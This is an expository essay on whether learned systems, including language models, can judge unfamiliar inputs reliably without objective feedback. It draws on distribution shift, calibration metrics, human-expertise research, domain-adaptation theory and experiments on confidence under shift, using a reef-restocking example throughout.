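# Can learned systems judge novel situations reliably without objective feedback?

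## The question, its terms, and why feedback is thought to matter

A learned system is a computer program whose behaviour comes mainly from fitting it to examples, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Spam filters and medical image classifiers are learned systems, and so are large language models, which learn from very large collections of text. People usually rely on such systems because somebody has compared the systems' answers with the right ones, but sometimes nobody can make that comparison. Suppose a conservation charity shows a language model a proposal to restock a dying reef with coral bred for warmer water, using an untried method, and asks how likely the reef is to be healthy in thirty years. The model answers 90%. Little in its training text resembled the proposal, and nobody can look up the answer, but the charity still has to decide this year how much to trust the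 estimate.

For this problem, an intuition is a judgement that a system gives without checking it against the world. Psychologists tend to add further conditions. Hogarth (2002), in *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition*, describes intuitive responses as those that people reach with little apparent effort and typically without conscious awareness. The book chapter *We Know More Than We Can Tell* describes an intuition as a feeling that rests on long experience and has an unconscious rationale. The reef case does not depend on whether a program has feelings or awareness. Even if a model writes several pages of reasoning before it gives its 90%, the figure is still an intuition as long as no observation or experiment has tested it.

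Ground truth is the correct answer, which someone could establish independently of the model. For the reef, it is what divers find there in thirty years. Objective feedback is information, derived from ground truth, about whether a judgement was right. A label is a recorded answer attached to an example. The people who train or test a system treat it as ground truth, even if it records a radiologist's misreading of a scan. Waters and Gobet, in *Trustworthy experts and untrustworthy experts*, draw a related distinction between objective feedback from reality, such as winning or losing a chess match, and subjective feedback from other people. Reviewers who find the model's case for the reef persuasive give subjective feedback, and they might well have approved an equally persuasive case for a doomed project.

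### Related, late and missing feedback

Saying that the charity lacks feedback is ambiguous, because it may still have feedback on related cases. Other people have restocked other reefs with other corals, and their records show which colonies survived. A tester can train a model on some of those records and see how well it does on the rest. It remains uncertain how far success on those reefs extends to the new one.

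Feedback may also come late. The divers will go down and find out in thirty years, which doesn't help anyone who has to decide now. But someone who had kept all of a model's old forecasts could by then score many of them, as researchers already do with human forecasters of political events.

Some questions never receive feedback. If the charity turns the proposal down, no one will learn what the reef would have become. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe the same problem in hiring. Managers see how the people they hired perform but never see how the rejected candidates would have performed, so they have trouble finding out whether the cues they select on predict anything. Feedback is even harder to get on whether it is right to replace a wild species with a bred one, because people disagree about whether that question has an answer that anyone could establish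 independently. Philosophers' intuitions about imagined cases face much the same problem.

### How an input can be new

The reef proposal is an out-of-distribution input, meaning an input of a kind that is rare or absent in the training data. Distribution shift is the broader term for any difference between the data a model learned from and the data on which people use it. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) writes the condition as p_train ≠ p_test. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), which concerns software that models students' learning, derives the main varieties from a single identity. Let X be the input and Y the right answer. Then

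P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) P(X) = P(X | Y) P(Y),

and a shift can alter one factor in a product while its partner stays as it was.

In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the right answer for any given input stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night, when pedestrians look different but should still be classified as pedestrians. Language models face covariate shift all the time because people's requests vary with the date, the place and the group of users. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) measures this drift and tests 81 models under it.

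Label shift is a change in P(Y), the base rates of the answers, while each answer still produces the same kinds of input. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* uses diagnosis as an example, because diseases cause symptoms. Suppose that 90% of flu patients have a certain cough and 10% of other patients do. When one patient in ten has flu, half of the patients with the cough have flu. In an epidemic where half of all patients have flu, 90% of those with the cough have it. A model that learned to predict a 50% chance of flu from the cough would then be badly underconfident.

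Concept shift is a change in P(Y | X), so that the same input now has a different correct answer. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) gives the example of a word that once signalled a negative opinion but has become slang for something good. According to *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models*, this is perhaps the hardest shift to adapt to, because P(Y | X) is what a model learns to estimate from labelled examples.

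It is also the kind of change that can pass unnoticed. In an experiment on models for tabular data, *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) left the inputs of a test batch untouched and permuted which class counted as the right answer. Accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points on nine of ten datasets. A monitor that tried to detect the shift without labels scored within 0.03 of its score on unchanged data, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Skewing the proportions of the classes barely affected accuracy, but the monitor detected the change wherever it altered the inputs substantially. The permutation is artificial, and real meanings seldom change so completely, but it shows that detecting unfamiliar inputs is different from detecting wrong answers. In the reef case, if warmer seas have changed what kills coral, features of a proposal that used to predict success may no longer do so,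 even though the proposal will read just as it would have before.

### Feedback on the next word

Language models are a complicated case because in one sense they never lack feedback. In pretraining, the first stage of their training, a model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training procedure compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the model to give that token a higher probability. This repeats at each position in an enormous corpus, and the feedback is immediate and exact.

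Pretraining gives a model feedback on what somebody wrote, though. If the corpus contains a thousand confident retellings of a false story and one correction, a model that continues the false version will usually predict the next word better. Truth still affects training indirectly. Many texts describe the same world, so knowing about that world helps a model predict them. Some texts also record outcomes that were objective feedback for somebody else ("the transplanted colonies bleached within two years"). But no step in pretraining compares a claim with what it describes.

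A model that has had only this training is a base model. Developers usually train it further to be a useful assistant, which makes it a post-trained model. This further training may use objective feedback, such as a program checking a sum or running code, or people's ratings of the answers they prefer. Some researchers instead use an intrinsic reward, a training signal computed from the model's own outputs, such as its confidence or its majority answer. Others try to get a judgement from a pretrained model without any labels for the task (unsupervised elicitation), or train on easy examples with trusted labels and use the resulting model on harder ones (easy-to-hard generalization). These methods address a lack of ground truth during training. The charity's problem is a lack of ground truth when the model is used, and either problem can occur without the other.

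### Scoring a stated confidence

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Calibration is a property of many answers taken together, so if the system gives the reef project a 90% chance of success and the reef dies, that alone does not show that 90% was wrong. One in ten projects that deserve 90% will fail.

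A model might state 90% confidence in each of its answers to 50 familiar questions and 50 novel ones, then get 45 of the familiar questions and 30 of the novel ones right. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence, weighted by group size. Since every answer here has the same confidence, each set of questions forms a single group, and its ECE is the gap for that group. The ECE is 0.90 − 0.90 = 0 on the familiar questions and 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 on the novel ones.

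The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. At 90%, a right answer contributes 0.1² = 0.01 and a wrong one 0.9² = 0.81. The model's score is therefore (45 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.81) / 50 = 0.09 on the familiar set and (30 × 0.01 + 20 × 0.81) / 50 = 0.33 on the novel set. If the model had given 60% on the novel questions, its score there would have been 0.24.

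That is an improvement, but 0.24 is still poor, since a model that answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. When all the answers in a set have the same confidence c, and a fraction a of them are right, the Brier score is (c − a)² + a(1 − a). Stating 60% makes the first term zero, but the second remains because the model cannot distinguish the 30 right answers from the 20 wrong ones. The ability to do so is called discrimination. Its usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting as half. When every answer has the same confidence, every comparison is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance.

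| Questions | Stated confidence | Right | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 familiar | 90% | 45 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 50 novel | 90% | 30 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 50 novel | 60% | 30 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| All 100 | 90% throughout | 75 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| All 100 | 75% throughout | 75 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| All 100 | 90% on familiar, 60% on novel | 75 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.70 |

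In the rows for all 100 questions, a model that gives 75% throughout has an ECE of zero, although it is overconfident on the novel half and underconfident on the familiar half. A claim that a model "is calibrated" is therefore incomplete without the mix of questions, since the same model may not be calibrated on a different mix. In the last row, the model's confidence only separates familiar questions from novel ones. This raises its AUROC on the mixture to 0.70, even though its confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones within either half.

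Every figure in the table depends on knowing the answers. There is no answer yet for the reef, so the charity can only use a calibration figure measured on other questions. How well that figure applies depends on how closely those questions resemble this one.

### The evidence from human experts

Much of the case that good judgement needs feedback comes from psychology. Kahneman and Klein (2009) make a version of it in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, having come to the subject from opposite directions. Klein had studied commanders of firefighting companies, who usually thought of a single course of action, imagined carrying it out, and acted on it if it seemed likely to work. Kahneman had spent much of his career studying flawed intuitions, including his own. When he assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army in the 1950s, he felt sure he could predict how each would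 do. Statistics from the training school showed that the assessments had negligible validity, but he still felt certain.

Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree about a lot but mostly agreed. Following Herbert Simon, they treat skilled intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation gives the expert access to something in memory that supplies the answer. This requires an environment with valid cues, meaning things one can identify that have a stable relationship to what happens next. The person also needs an adequate opportunity to learn the cues through prolonged practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback. Nurses in neonatal intensive care units, for example, could detect infants with life-threatening infections before the blood tests came back positive, though at first they could not describe how. Researchers who questioned them about particular incidents identified a range of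 cues, some of them new to the medical literature. A stock trader may have just as much practice but has no valid cues in public information, because if that information could predict a share's price, the price would already reflect it.

Feedback without valid cues teaches nothing, which Waters and Gobet illustrate with roulette. The gambler gets prompt and accurate results after every spin and can practise for as long as the money lasts, and there is no relationship to learn. (Gamblers find patterns anyway.)

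Feedback can also be plentiful and wrong. Hogarth calls a learning environment kind if it gives people accurate and timely feedback, and wicked if feedback is lacking or misleading. In a wicked environment, people can become confident in responses that are quite inaccurate. His best-known example is a physician in early twentieth-century New York who believed he could diagnose typhoid in its early stages from the look of the tongue. He felt each patient's tongue before making his prediction, and he was always right because his hands carried the disease from one patient to the next.

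Later work framed this idea in terms very close to distribution shift. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, compare the setting in which a person learns with the target setting in which they apply what they learned. The environment is kind when the information in the two settings matches, apart from random error, and wicked when the mismatch is systematic. They imagine a personnel manager who uses a test to select applicants. If the firm has never hired anyone who scored below 10, the manager doesn't know how low scorers would perform. If the local university lowers its standards and the strongest candidates stop applying, the manager's experience is with people who no longer apply. And if the firm gives its recruits excellent mentors, their good performance makes the test look better than it is. Hogarth and colleagues note that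 a larger sample might not help when the mismatch is systematic. They also allow that a changing environment can be kind if the learner can infer the nature of the change from past experience, as with the seasons, so novelty alone does not make a judgement unreliable.

Larrick and Feiler report that when people are 90% confident in a prediction, they are typically right about 70% of the time. Weather forecasters are the well-known exception. When they gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time. They forecast every day and learn the result within a day, whereas a clinical psychologist may never learn with certainty whether a patient had a given condition. This comparison suggests that feedback helps, but it does not isolate its effect, because the weather is also more predictable than most of what clinicians judge. Larrick and Feiler cite both feedback and predictability as factors.

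Kahneman and Klein argue that confidence misleads because it often reflects how well pieces of information agree with one another, and flimsy, redundant pieces can agree very well. A correct intuition feels no different from a faulty one. Experts can be good at noticing that a situation is anomalous, because this depends on patterns in the outside world, but they are much worse at telling their own sound intuitions from their unsound ones. Experts can also be skilled at some tasks in their field and not others. Auditors who are skilled with accounts receivable may do much less well with signs of fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Kahneman and Klein therefore advise anyone evaluating a judgement to set confidence aside and examine how regular the environment is and what chance the judge had to learn its regularities.

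### What carries over to a learned system

The requirement of valid cues applies equally to learned systems because it concerns the environment, not the learner. If nothing available today predicts the state of the reef in thirty years, no amount of training will produce a good forecast of it.

The requirement of practice with rapid feedback applies differently to a model than to a person. People need rapid feedback partly because they must connect an outcome to a judgement they may barely remember. A training set can pair a decision from 1990 with its result from 2020, so a delay in past cases need not put a model at a disadvantage. The experience also doesn't have to be the model's own. Larrick and Feiler stress that human expertise is already largely collective, as when medical students learn treatments from thousands of past studies before they see patients. A language model can learn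 from the recorded outcomes of millions of people, far more than any physician could meet or read about.

But it learns from the record, and records have the same faults that Hogarth's manager had to contend with. Presumably, people write more readily about reefs that recovered than about those that did not. Collective wisdom can also stay wrong. Doctors accepted bloodletting for centuries, and a model that learned only from their writings would have had excellent feedback on what doctors wrote but none on whether patients would have done better without bloodletting.

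Consistency is one advantage of learned systems that does not depend on feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe a study by Lewis Goldberg in which 29 clinicians judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a simple statistical model to each clinician's judgements, not to the true diagnoses. On new cases, the models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, apparently because they applied each person's policy without the noise. A system can therefore be more accurate than the people it learned from without access to the correct answers. But imitation cannot correct a mistake that is part of the policy, and Goldberg could only discover the improvement because he had independent diagnoses to check against.

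Kahneman and Klein also list conditions for using an algorithm in place of a person's judgement, including a reliable and measurable criterion, a body of similar cases, and a low likelihood that changing conditions will make the algorithm obsolete. The reef proposal does badly on all of these. But when they wrote the list, the typical algorithm was a regression on a handful of variables. A language model draws on much more information, so a wider range of cases may now count as similar, though only experiments can show how much wider.

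The finding about confidence does not automatically apply to machines, because it concerns a human feeling, while a model's 90% is an output whose relation to accuracy depends on how developers trained the model. A model's confidence is also far easier to test than a fire commander's, since one can give the model ten thousand answerable questions in an afternoon and check how often it is right when it reports 90%. Fractionated expertise is the reason to treat the result with caution. Kahneman and Klein found that neither professionals nor the people observing them can easily tell where real skill stops, and a good score on ten thousand questions with known answers does not establish whether the model's skill extends to the reef case.

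## What can be proved about judgement on unfamiliar inputs

Learning theorists have studied a simplified version of the charity's problem. Someone has a model, many old cases with correct labels, and many new inputs without labels, so feedback was plentiful in training and is missing only for the new inputs. Theorists call the distribution of the old cases the source and that of the new inputs the target. They ask whether any method can use this information to work out how accurate the model is on the target.

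### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose a model learns from records of which restocked reefs survived in seas that never got warmer than 30°C, then predicts survival or death for each of a hundred proposed reefs in warmer water. Its predictions for the new reefs are 100% accurate in one possible world and 0% accurate in another. The model makes the same predictions with the same confidence in both worlds, because the records and proposals are the same.

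Any method of estimating that accuracy receives identical data in both worlds, so it returns the same estimate, e%. The estimate is off by 100 − e points in world A and by e points in world B. These errors add up to 100, so at least one of them is 50 or more. A method that uses randomness does no better on average. Collecting a million more proposals, inspecting the model's internals or comparing it with a second model doesn't help, because the results are the same in both worlds. The model's average confidence is also the same in both, so it differs from the model's accuracy by at least 50 points in one of them.

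Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Suppose someone knows the labelled source distribution and the distribution of target inputs perfectly, and makes some assumptions about the shift between source and target. They can work out an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy if and only if this knowledge and these assumptions allow only one P(Y | X) on the target.

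To see why, suppose that two possibilities remain, P and P′, and that a classifier answers "dies" wherever P gives survival a higher probability than P′ does, and "survives" wherever P gives it a lower one. The classifier makes more errors under P than under P′, and the difference in error rates equals the average gap between the two probabilities over the new inputs. If P gives every new reef an 80% chance of survival and P′ gives it 60%, the classifier is 20% accurate under P and 40% accurate under P′, so any estimate of its accuracy is at least 10 points off under one of them. Garg and colleagues conclude that identifying a classifier's accuracy is in general as hard as identifying the best predictor. Someone who could grade any model on the new reefs without labels would already know enough to predict which reefs survive about as well as anyone could.

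### What an assumption about the shift buys

Estimating accuracy therefore requires an assumption, and the estimate depends on which assumption is used. In the earlier flu example, one patient in ten has flu, and a certain cough occurs in 90% of flu patients and 10% of other patients. A clinic diagnoses flu whenever a patient has the cough. One month the share of patients with the cough rises from 18% to 50%, and no test results are back yet.

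If the cause is an epidemic, this is label shift. Flu still produces the cough 90% of the time, and the clinic's rule is wrong about 10% of flu patients and 10% of the others, so its error rate is 10%. If the clinic has instead started taking referrals of people with coughs, this is covariate shift, and a coughing patient is as likely to have flu as before, which is 50%. The rule is then wrong about half of the coughing patients, who are now half of all patients, and about 1% of the rest, so its error rate is about 26%. The labelled records and the new unlabelled patients are the same in both cases. Garg and colleagues show, in a similar example with bell-shaped distributions, that the two assumptions give different errors for every classifier, so no method can estimate the error correctly under both.

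A system can adjust to label shift by correcting its base rates. If a fraction π of the new patients have flu, the share with the cough should be 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π). Setting this equal to the observed 0.5 gives π = 0.5 without any test results, and Bayes' rule then raises the probability of flu given the cough from 50% to 90%. This works only because flu produces the cough at a different rate from other conditions. If the rates were equal, the share of coughing patients would be the same for every value of π.

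Under covariate shift, the remedy is to reweight the old cases so that they resemble the new ones. Each old case x gets the weight

w(x) = p_target(x) / p_source(x),

the ratio of how common such an input is in the target to how common it is in the source. Because the right answers for a given input have not changed, the model's weighted error on the source equals, on average, its error on the target.

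Suppose the charity's records cover 1,000 reefs, 990 in cool water and 10 in warm, and half of the new proposals are for warm water. Each cool reef gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.99, or about 0.505, and each warm reef a weight of 0.5 / 0.01 = 50. If the model was wrong about 99 of the cool reefs and 4 of the warm ones, its unweighted error rate is 10.3%, while the weighted estimate is (99 × 0.505 + 4 × 50) / 1,000 = 25%.

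Four reefs account for four-fifths of that estimate, and one more mistake on a warm reef would have raised it to 30%. If the model's true error rate on warm reefs is 40%, chance variation in a sample of ten gives the estimate a standard deviation of almost 8 percentage points. The effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², summarises this loss of precision. Here it is about 40, so the thousand records give about as much precision as forty equally weighted ones. If the records contained no warm reefs, the weight would require dividing by zero, and reweighting could not produce an estimate.

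Weighted conformal prediction uses the same weights to put a range around a single forecast. In the unweighted version, a model forecasts the coral cover of 99 source reefs that it did not train on, and someone ranks its errors by size. If a hundredth reef comes from the same distribution, its error is equally likely to take any of the hundred places in the combined ranking. With 90% probability, then, it is no larger than the 90th smallest of the 99 old errors. The forecast plus or minus that amount covers the truth at least 90% of the time, however bad the model is. (A bad model simply gets a wide range.)

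Under covariate shift, the new error is more likely to fall at some places in the ranking than at others. The weighted version gives each error, including the new reef's unknown one, a share of probability proportional to its reef's weight. It treats the unknown error as infinitely large. The range extends to the error at which the shares, added from the smallest error upward, first reach 90%. If the weights are exactly right, this restores coverage of at least 90%, averaged over new cases.

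Suppose the 99 old reefs each have a weight of 1. A new reef that also has a weight of 1 has a share of 1/100, and the calculation goes as before. A new reef with a weight of 20 has a share of 20/119, or about 17%. The shares of the old errors then add up to only 83%, which is short of 90%, so the range has to include every possible value. That is the right result for a reef with few counterparts in the records, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to restock it.

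### A bound that includes an unknown

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, do not require the right answers to stay the same. They prove that, for a question with two possible answers,

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

Here h is the rule the model learned, out of a class H of rules it could have learned. The error rates of h on the source and target are ε_S(h) and ε_T(h).

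The divergence d(S, T) measures how much the old and new inputs differ in ways that rules in H can distinguish. Any two rules in H disagree on some fraction of the old inputs and some fraction of the new ones, and half of d is the largest difference between those fractions across all pairs of rules. If two rules agree about every old reef but disagree about 30% of the new ones, ½ d is at least 0.3. Measuring d takes no labels. In practice, one trains a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, and the better it separates them, the larger the divergence.

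The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single rule can achieve on the source and target. Ben-David and colleagues give the example of a spam filter that learns from some users' email and serves a new user. The new user's mail may look different, but people mostly agree on what counts as spam, so one rule could do well for everybody and λ is small. For the reefs, λ is small if one rule about what kills coral holds in both cooler and warmer seas.

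The proof compares h with the best joint rule, h*. On a new input, h can be wrong only if h* is wrong or the two disagree. Their disagreement rate on new inputs exceeds their rate on old inputs by at most ½ d. On an old input, they can disagree only if at least one is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*). Adding these terms gives the bound. For example, if the source error is 5%, ½ d is 10% and λ is 2%, the target error is at most 17%.

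λ includes the error of h* on the target, which nobody can calculate without target labels. In *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020) review more than a decade of such bounds. The bounds use many different measures of divergence, but most contain a term of this kind. Redko and colleagues call it non-estimable and note that quantifying it usually takes some labelled target data.

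The source error and the divergence are the same in worlds A and B, since neither depends on the new labels, so only λ can differ. If the model made no mistakes on the old reefs and ½ d is 0.1, λ is zero in world A, but in world B it must be at least 0.9, because the true error is 1. A more flexible class of rules does not remove the problem. It might contain a rule that fits the old reefs and also gets every new reef right in world B, which would reduce λ to zero. But that rule and h would agree on all the old reefs and disagree on all the new ones, so ½ d would be 1.

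Redko and colleagues illustrate this trade-off with two intermixed sets of points. Curved classifiers could tell the sets apart but straight-line ones could not, so the measured divergence depended heavily on the class of rules. A large neural network can express so many rules that the bound will often exceed 100% and therefore rule out no error rate. Even for simple classes, allowing for sampling error can make the bound loose. For rules that draw a straight line through a plane, this allowance alone is about 11 percentage points with 100,000 unlabelled examples from each side and 95% confidence.

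The bound also suggests training the model to learn features that have the same distribution in the source and the target, so that the divergence disappears. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives a counterexample in which a model has such features and a low source error but still fails on the target. For example, suppose a coral thrives between 21°C and 31°C and dies outside that range. The old sites are spread evenly between 20°C and 22°C, and the new ones between 30°C and 32°C. If a model records only how far each site is above the coldest one in its region, this feature is spread evenly from 0 to 2 degrees in both regions. The rule "thrives if more than one degree above the coldest" is always right on the old sites and always wrong on the new ones. The coral's biology is the same in both regions, but the feature discards the absolute temperature, which determines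 whether the coral thrives.

### How little the usual assumptions guarantee

Redko and colleagues report that *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) shows two combinations of reasonable assumptions to be insufficient: covariate shift with a small divergence, and covariate shift with a small λ. In each case, for any learning method, there is an assignment of correct answers for which the method has at least a one-half probability of being wrong on at least half of the target.

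One construction places numbered points along a line. The odd-numbered points are old and have the answer "no", while the even-numbered points are new and have the answer "yes". The only available rules are cut-offs, which answer "yes" below the cut-off and "no" above it. Any cut-off has nearly the same proportion of old and new points below it. One cut-off is right about all the old points and another is right about all the new ones, but none does well on both. Covariate shift, the assumption that the same input keeps the same answer, holds trivially because no point appears in both sets. The assumption implies nothing about inputs that aren't among the old points.

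Ben David and colleagues also show that reweighting can correct a model's errors on one task and cause errors on another, even when the available data look the same for both. Suppose old inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The right answer is "yes" up to 0.7, "no" from 0.7 to 0.9, and "yes" again above that. A model that answers "yes" below a single cut-off and "no" above it does best with a cut-off of 0.7, which gets 10% of the old inputs wrong. All the new inputs lie above 0.9. If their right answers are still "yes", this model gets every new input wrong, while reweighting moves the cut-off to 1 and gets them all right. If their right answers have changed to "no", the original model gets them all right and the reweighted one gets them all wrong.

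Larger samples are a weak substitute for target labels. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation and the Utility of Unlabeled Target Samples*, consider an extremely favourable situation. The right answers are the same in source and target, and either all the new cases are "yes" or all of them are "no". Every kind of input in the target is at least half as common in the source, and the divergence is zero. One labelled target case would settle the matter. Without it, as Redko and colleagues state the theorem, no method can guarantee an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ unless the old and new samples together contain at least

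√((1 − 2(ε + δ)) · N)

examples, where N is the number of possible inputs. If sixty yes-or-no facts describe each reef, N is 2⁶⁰, and a 90% chance of an error below 10% takes more than 800 million examples.

The reason resembles the birthday problem. Suppose that half of the possible inputs have the answer "yes", in no discernible pattern, and that the new cases are either all "yes" cases or all "no" cases. An unlabelled new case helps determine which only if it matches an old labelled case, and such matches are rare with 2⁶⁰ possible inputs.

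The condition "no discernible pattern" matters, because guarantees become possible if similar inputs have similar answers. Redko and colleagues describe one for the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each new case the answer of the most similar old case. Suppose each input consists of ten measurements on a scale from 0 to 1, and inputs with opposite answers are always at least half a unit apart. Suppose also that source and target overlap as before. A large enough source sample then guarantees a low target error, even with no target data. But with the same 10% tolerances, the guarantee only applies to samples of more than 10⁴⁰ examples. The rule may do well with far fewer, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

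### Recognising that an input is unfamiliar

A system might at least recognise unfamiliar inputs and decline to judge them. A detector of unfamiliar inputs must often learn from familiar ones alone. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) ask when some algorithm, given enough familiar examples, can get arbitrarily close to the best detector in a given class, whatever the unfamiliar inputs turn out to be.

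If nothing restricts the unfamiliar inputs, no algorithm can learn to detect them reliably. Where familiar and unfamiliar inputs look alike, the best boundary between them depends on what the unfamiliar ones are like, and the training data contains none of them. Even without such overlap, learning can fail if there are infinitely many possible inputs and the detectors are of limited complexity, since unfamiliar inputs may lie in gaps that a finite sample has not revealed. Detection is learnable if there is no overlap, the set of possible inputs is finite and the class of detectors is rich enough. This guarantee also depends on knowing something about the unfamiliar inputs in advance.

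Detecting unfamiliar inputs would not answer the charity's question either. A perfect detector would flag all hundred proposals for warmer water in both world A and world B. In world A, the charity would then discard a hundred correct predictions.

### Whether worst cases matter

A natural objection is that world B is implausible, because a model that was right about reefs below 30°C would have to be wrong about every reef above it. The theorems show that for every method there is some world in which it fails, which leaves open whether some methods work in ours. Real environments have structure. The chemistry of heat stress does not change at 30°C because a dataset ends there, and a model that has picked up some of that chemistry may predict well beyond its data. Garg and colleagues also propose an estimator, average thresholded confidence, that comes close to the true accuracy on many real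 shifts, though it does worse when the new data contain subpopulations missing from training.

I think this objection is right about what the theorems rule out, which is guarantees and not success.

The structure may have to come from prior judgement rather than from the data. Someone who gives world A odds of 99 to 1 over world B can reasonably expect the model to be 99% accurate. But both worlds make the available data equally probable, so by Bayes' rule the odds are still 99 to 1 after seeing the data. The expected accuracy comes entirely from the prior judgement that world B is unlikely, and more data of the same kind would not correct that judgement if it were wrong.

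The judgement is easy for world B as described, but harder for less perverse alternatives. Coral might tolerate gradual warming up to some threshold and then die. If every reef on record is below that threshold, the records fit a smooth trend and a sudden collapse equally well. The charity can check that the trend is smooth below 30°C, but has to assume it stays smooth above 30°C, where it needs the prediction.

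The charity could partly check whether its model extrapolates by training one only on reefs below 28°C and testing it on those between 28°C and 30°C. If it does well there, and similar tests succeed for other corals and other oceans, the assumption that such models extrapolate becomes more credible. This is still an inference from earlier boundaries to a new one, and it would fail if there were a threshold at 31°C. A few colonies on a test plot in the warmer water would provide labels from the target itself, and in Ben-David and Urner's favourable case one such label was more useful than hundreds of millions of other examples. The charity would still have to wait most of its thirty years, but it could learn a good deal from a quick die-off.

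## Experiments on how confidence holds up under distribution shift

The theorems don't establish how badly a model's confidence fails on the kinds of shift that people actually meet. To measure this, researchers train a model on one labelled dataset and, if its confidence runs too high or too low, adjust the confidence using held-back examples from the same dataset. They then test the model on a second dataset that differs in some known way. Like the charity, the model never receives labels for the new data, but the researchers have them and can compute the ECE, Brier score and AUROC on both datasets.

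*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) is a large comparison of how dataset shift affects accuracy and calibration across existing methods for estimating a classifier's uncertainty. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (Xie, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites it for the finding that post-hoc methods perform poorly under shift. Post-hoc methods correct a trained model's confidence without changing the model itself. Temperature scaling, for example, divides the model's raw scores by one number, which researchers choose so that confidence matches accuracy on labelled validation data. A number that suits data on which the model is 90% accurate may well be wrong for data on which it is 60% accurate.

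Those classifiers chose from a fixed list of classes, and their confidence was the probability they gave to the top one. Language models answer questions on almost any subject, and several things could count as their confidence, including the probability of the answer's tokens and a percentage that the model states in words. It is also harder to tell what is new to a language model. In most recent experiments, shift means that the test questions differ from the last dataset the model trained on. Chemistry questions would count as a shift for a model last trained on maths problems, even though its pretraining data may have included plenty of chemistry.

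### When the ranking survives and the threshold does not

A video-language model, which answers questions about video, may confidently name the object a person will pick up before the hand has reached anything. In *Have I Seen Enough?*, Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026) looked for a sign inside such models that the relevant evidence had appeared. They left the model unchanged and trained a probe, a simple classifier that maps the model's internal activations to a score between 0 and 1. The training labels came from timestamps marking where in each video the answer is visible. The score therefore indicates whether the evidence has appeared, not whether the model's answer is right.

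The researchers fitted the probe on 3,059 sixteen-second clips and then applied it, without adjustment, to 3,913 clips from a different benchmark. Its AUROC was 0.78 on held-out videos from the original source and 0.75 on the new benchmark, where a probe trained on the new clips reached 0.83. A clip that contained the evidence still usually scored higher than one that did not. But the scores were far too high, averaging 0.94 when only 13% of the new clips contained the evidence. The difference, 0.81, is the expected calibration error (ECE). With the old threshold, the probe classed 99% of the clips as containing the evidence, but only 14% of those did. When the researchers chose a threshold using the new labels, accuracy rose to 87%.

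A rule that always answered "not yet" would also score about 87%, since that share of the clips lacked the evidence, so the 87% doesn't show a full recovery. The AUROC is better evidence that something useful carried over, because it depends only on the order of the scores. If every score rises by the same amount, the AUROC doesn't change, but a fixed threshold is now in the wrong place.

A change in base rates cannot explain the failure by itself. About 69% of the original clips contained the evidence, compared with 13% of the new ones. If nothing else had changed, the average score should have fallen, because clips without the evidence tend to score lower. The average was instead well above 69%, so something else about the new footage or questions must have raised the scores.

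Labels from eight of the new videos were enough to correct the threshold, although at this base rate even the best threshold does barely better than always giving the same answer. A model of reefs could fail in the same way, ranking sites sensibly but giving useless percentages. The charity could then use it to choose the most promising of ten sites, but not to decide whether any of them was worth restocking.

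### Unfamiliar questions and harder questions

Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B, an open language model, on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The model's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.065 on other questions from that set. It was about the same, 0.067, on SciQ, another set of science questions, but 0.183 on the harder ARC-Challenge and 0.254 on CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge.

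Most of the error in the two larger figures came from the difficulty of the questions, not the shift. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on ARC-Challenge itself, its ECE there was still 0.172, so unfamiliarity added only about 0.01. The model's confidence hardly changed with difficulty. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. That would put its average confidence between 97% and 99.5% on all four sets, while its accuracy ranged from 93% down to 72%.

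Xie and colleagues also tested a remedy, EUA-Cal. They noticed that in several image classifiers and language models, ECE reached its lowest point early in training, then rose while accuracy improved only slightly. EUA-Cal saves the early version and trains the model again, with a penalty for moving too far from the early version's predictions. A second penalty uses the early version's internal representations in a similar way.

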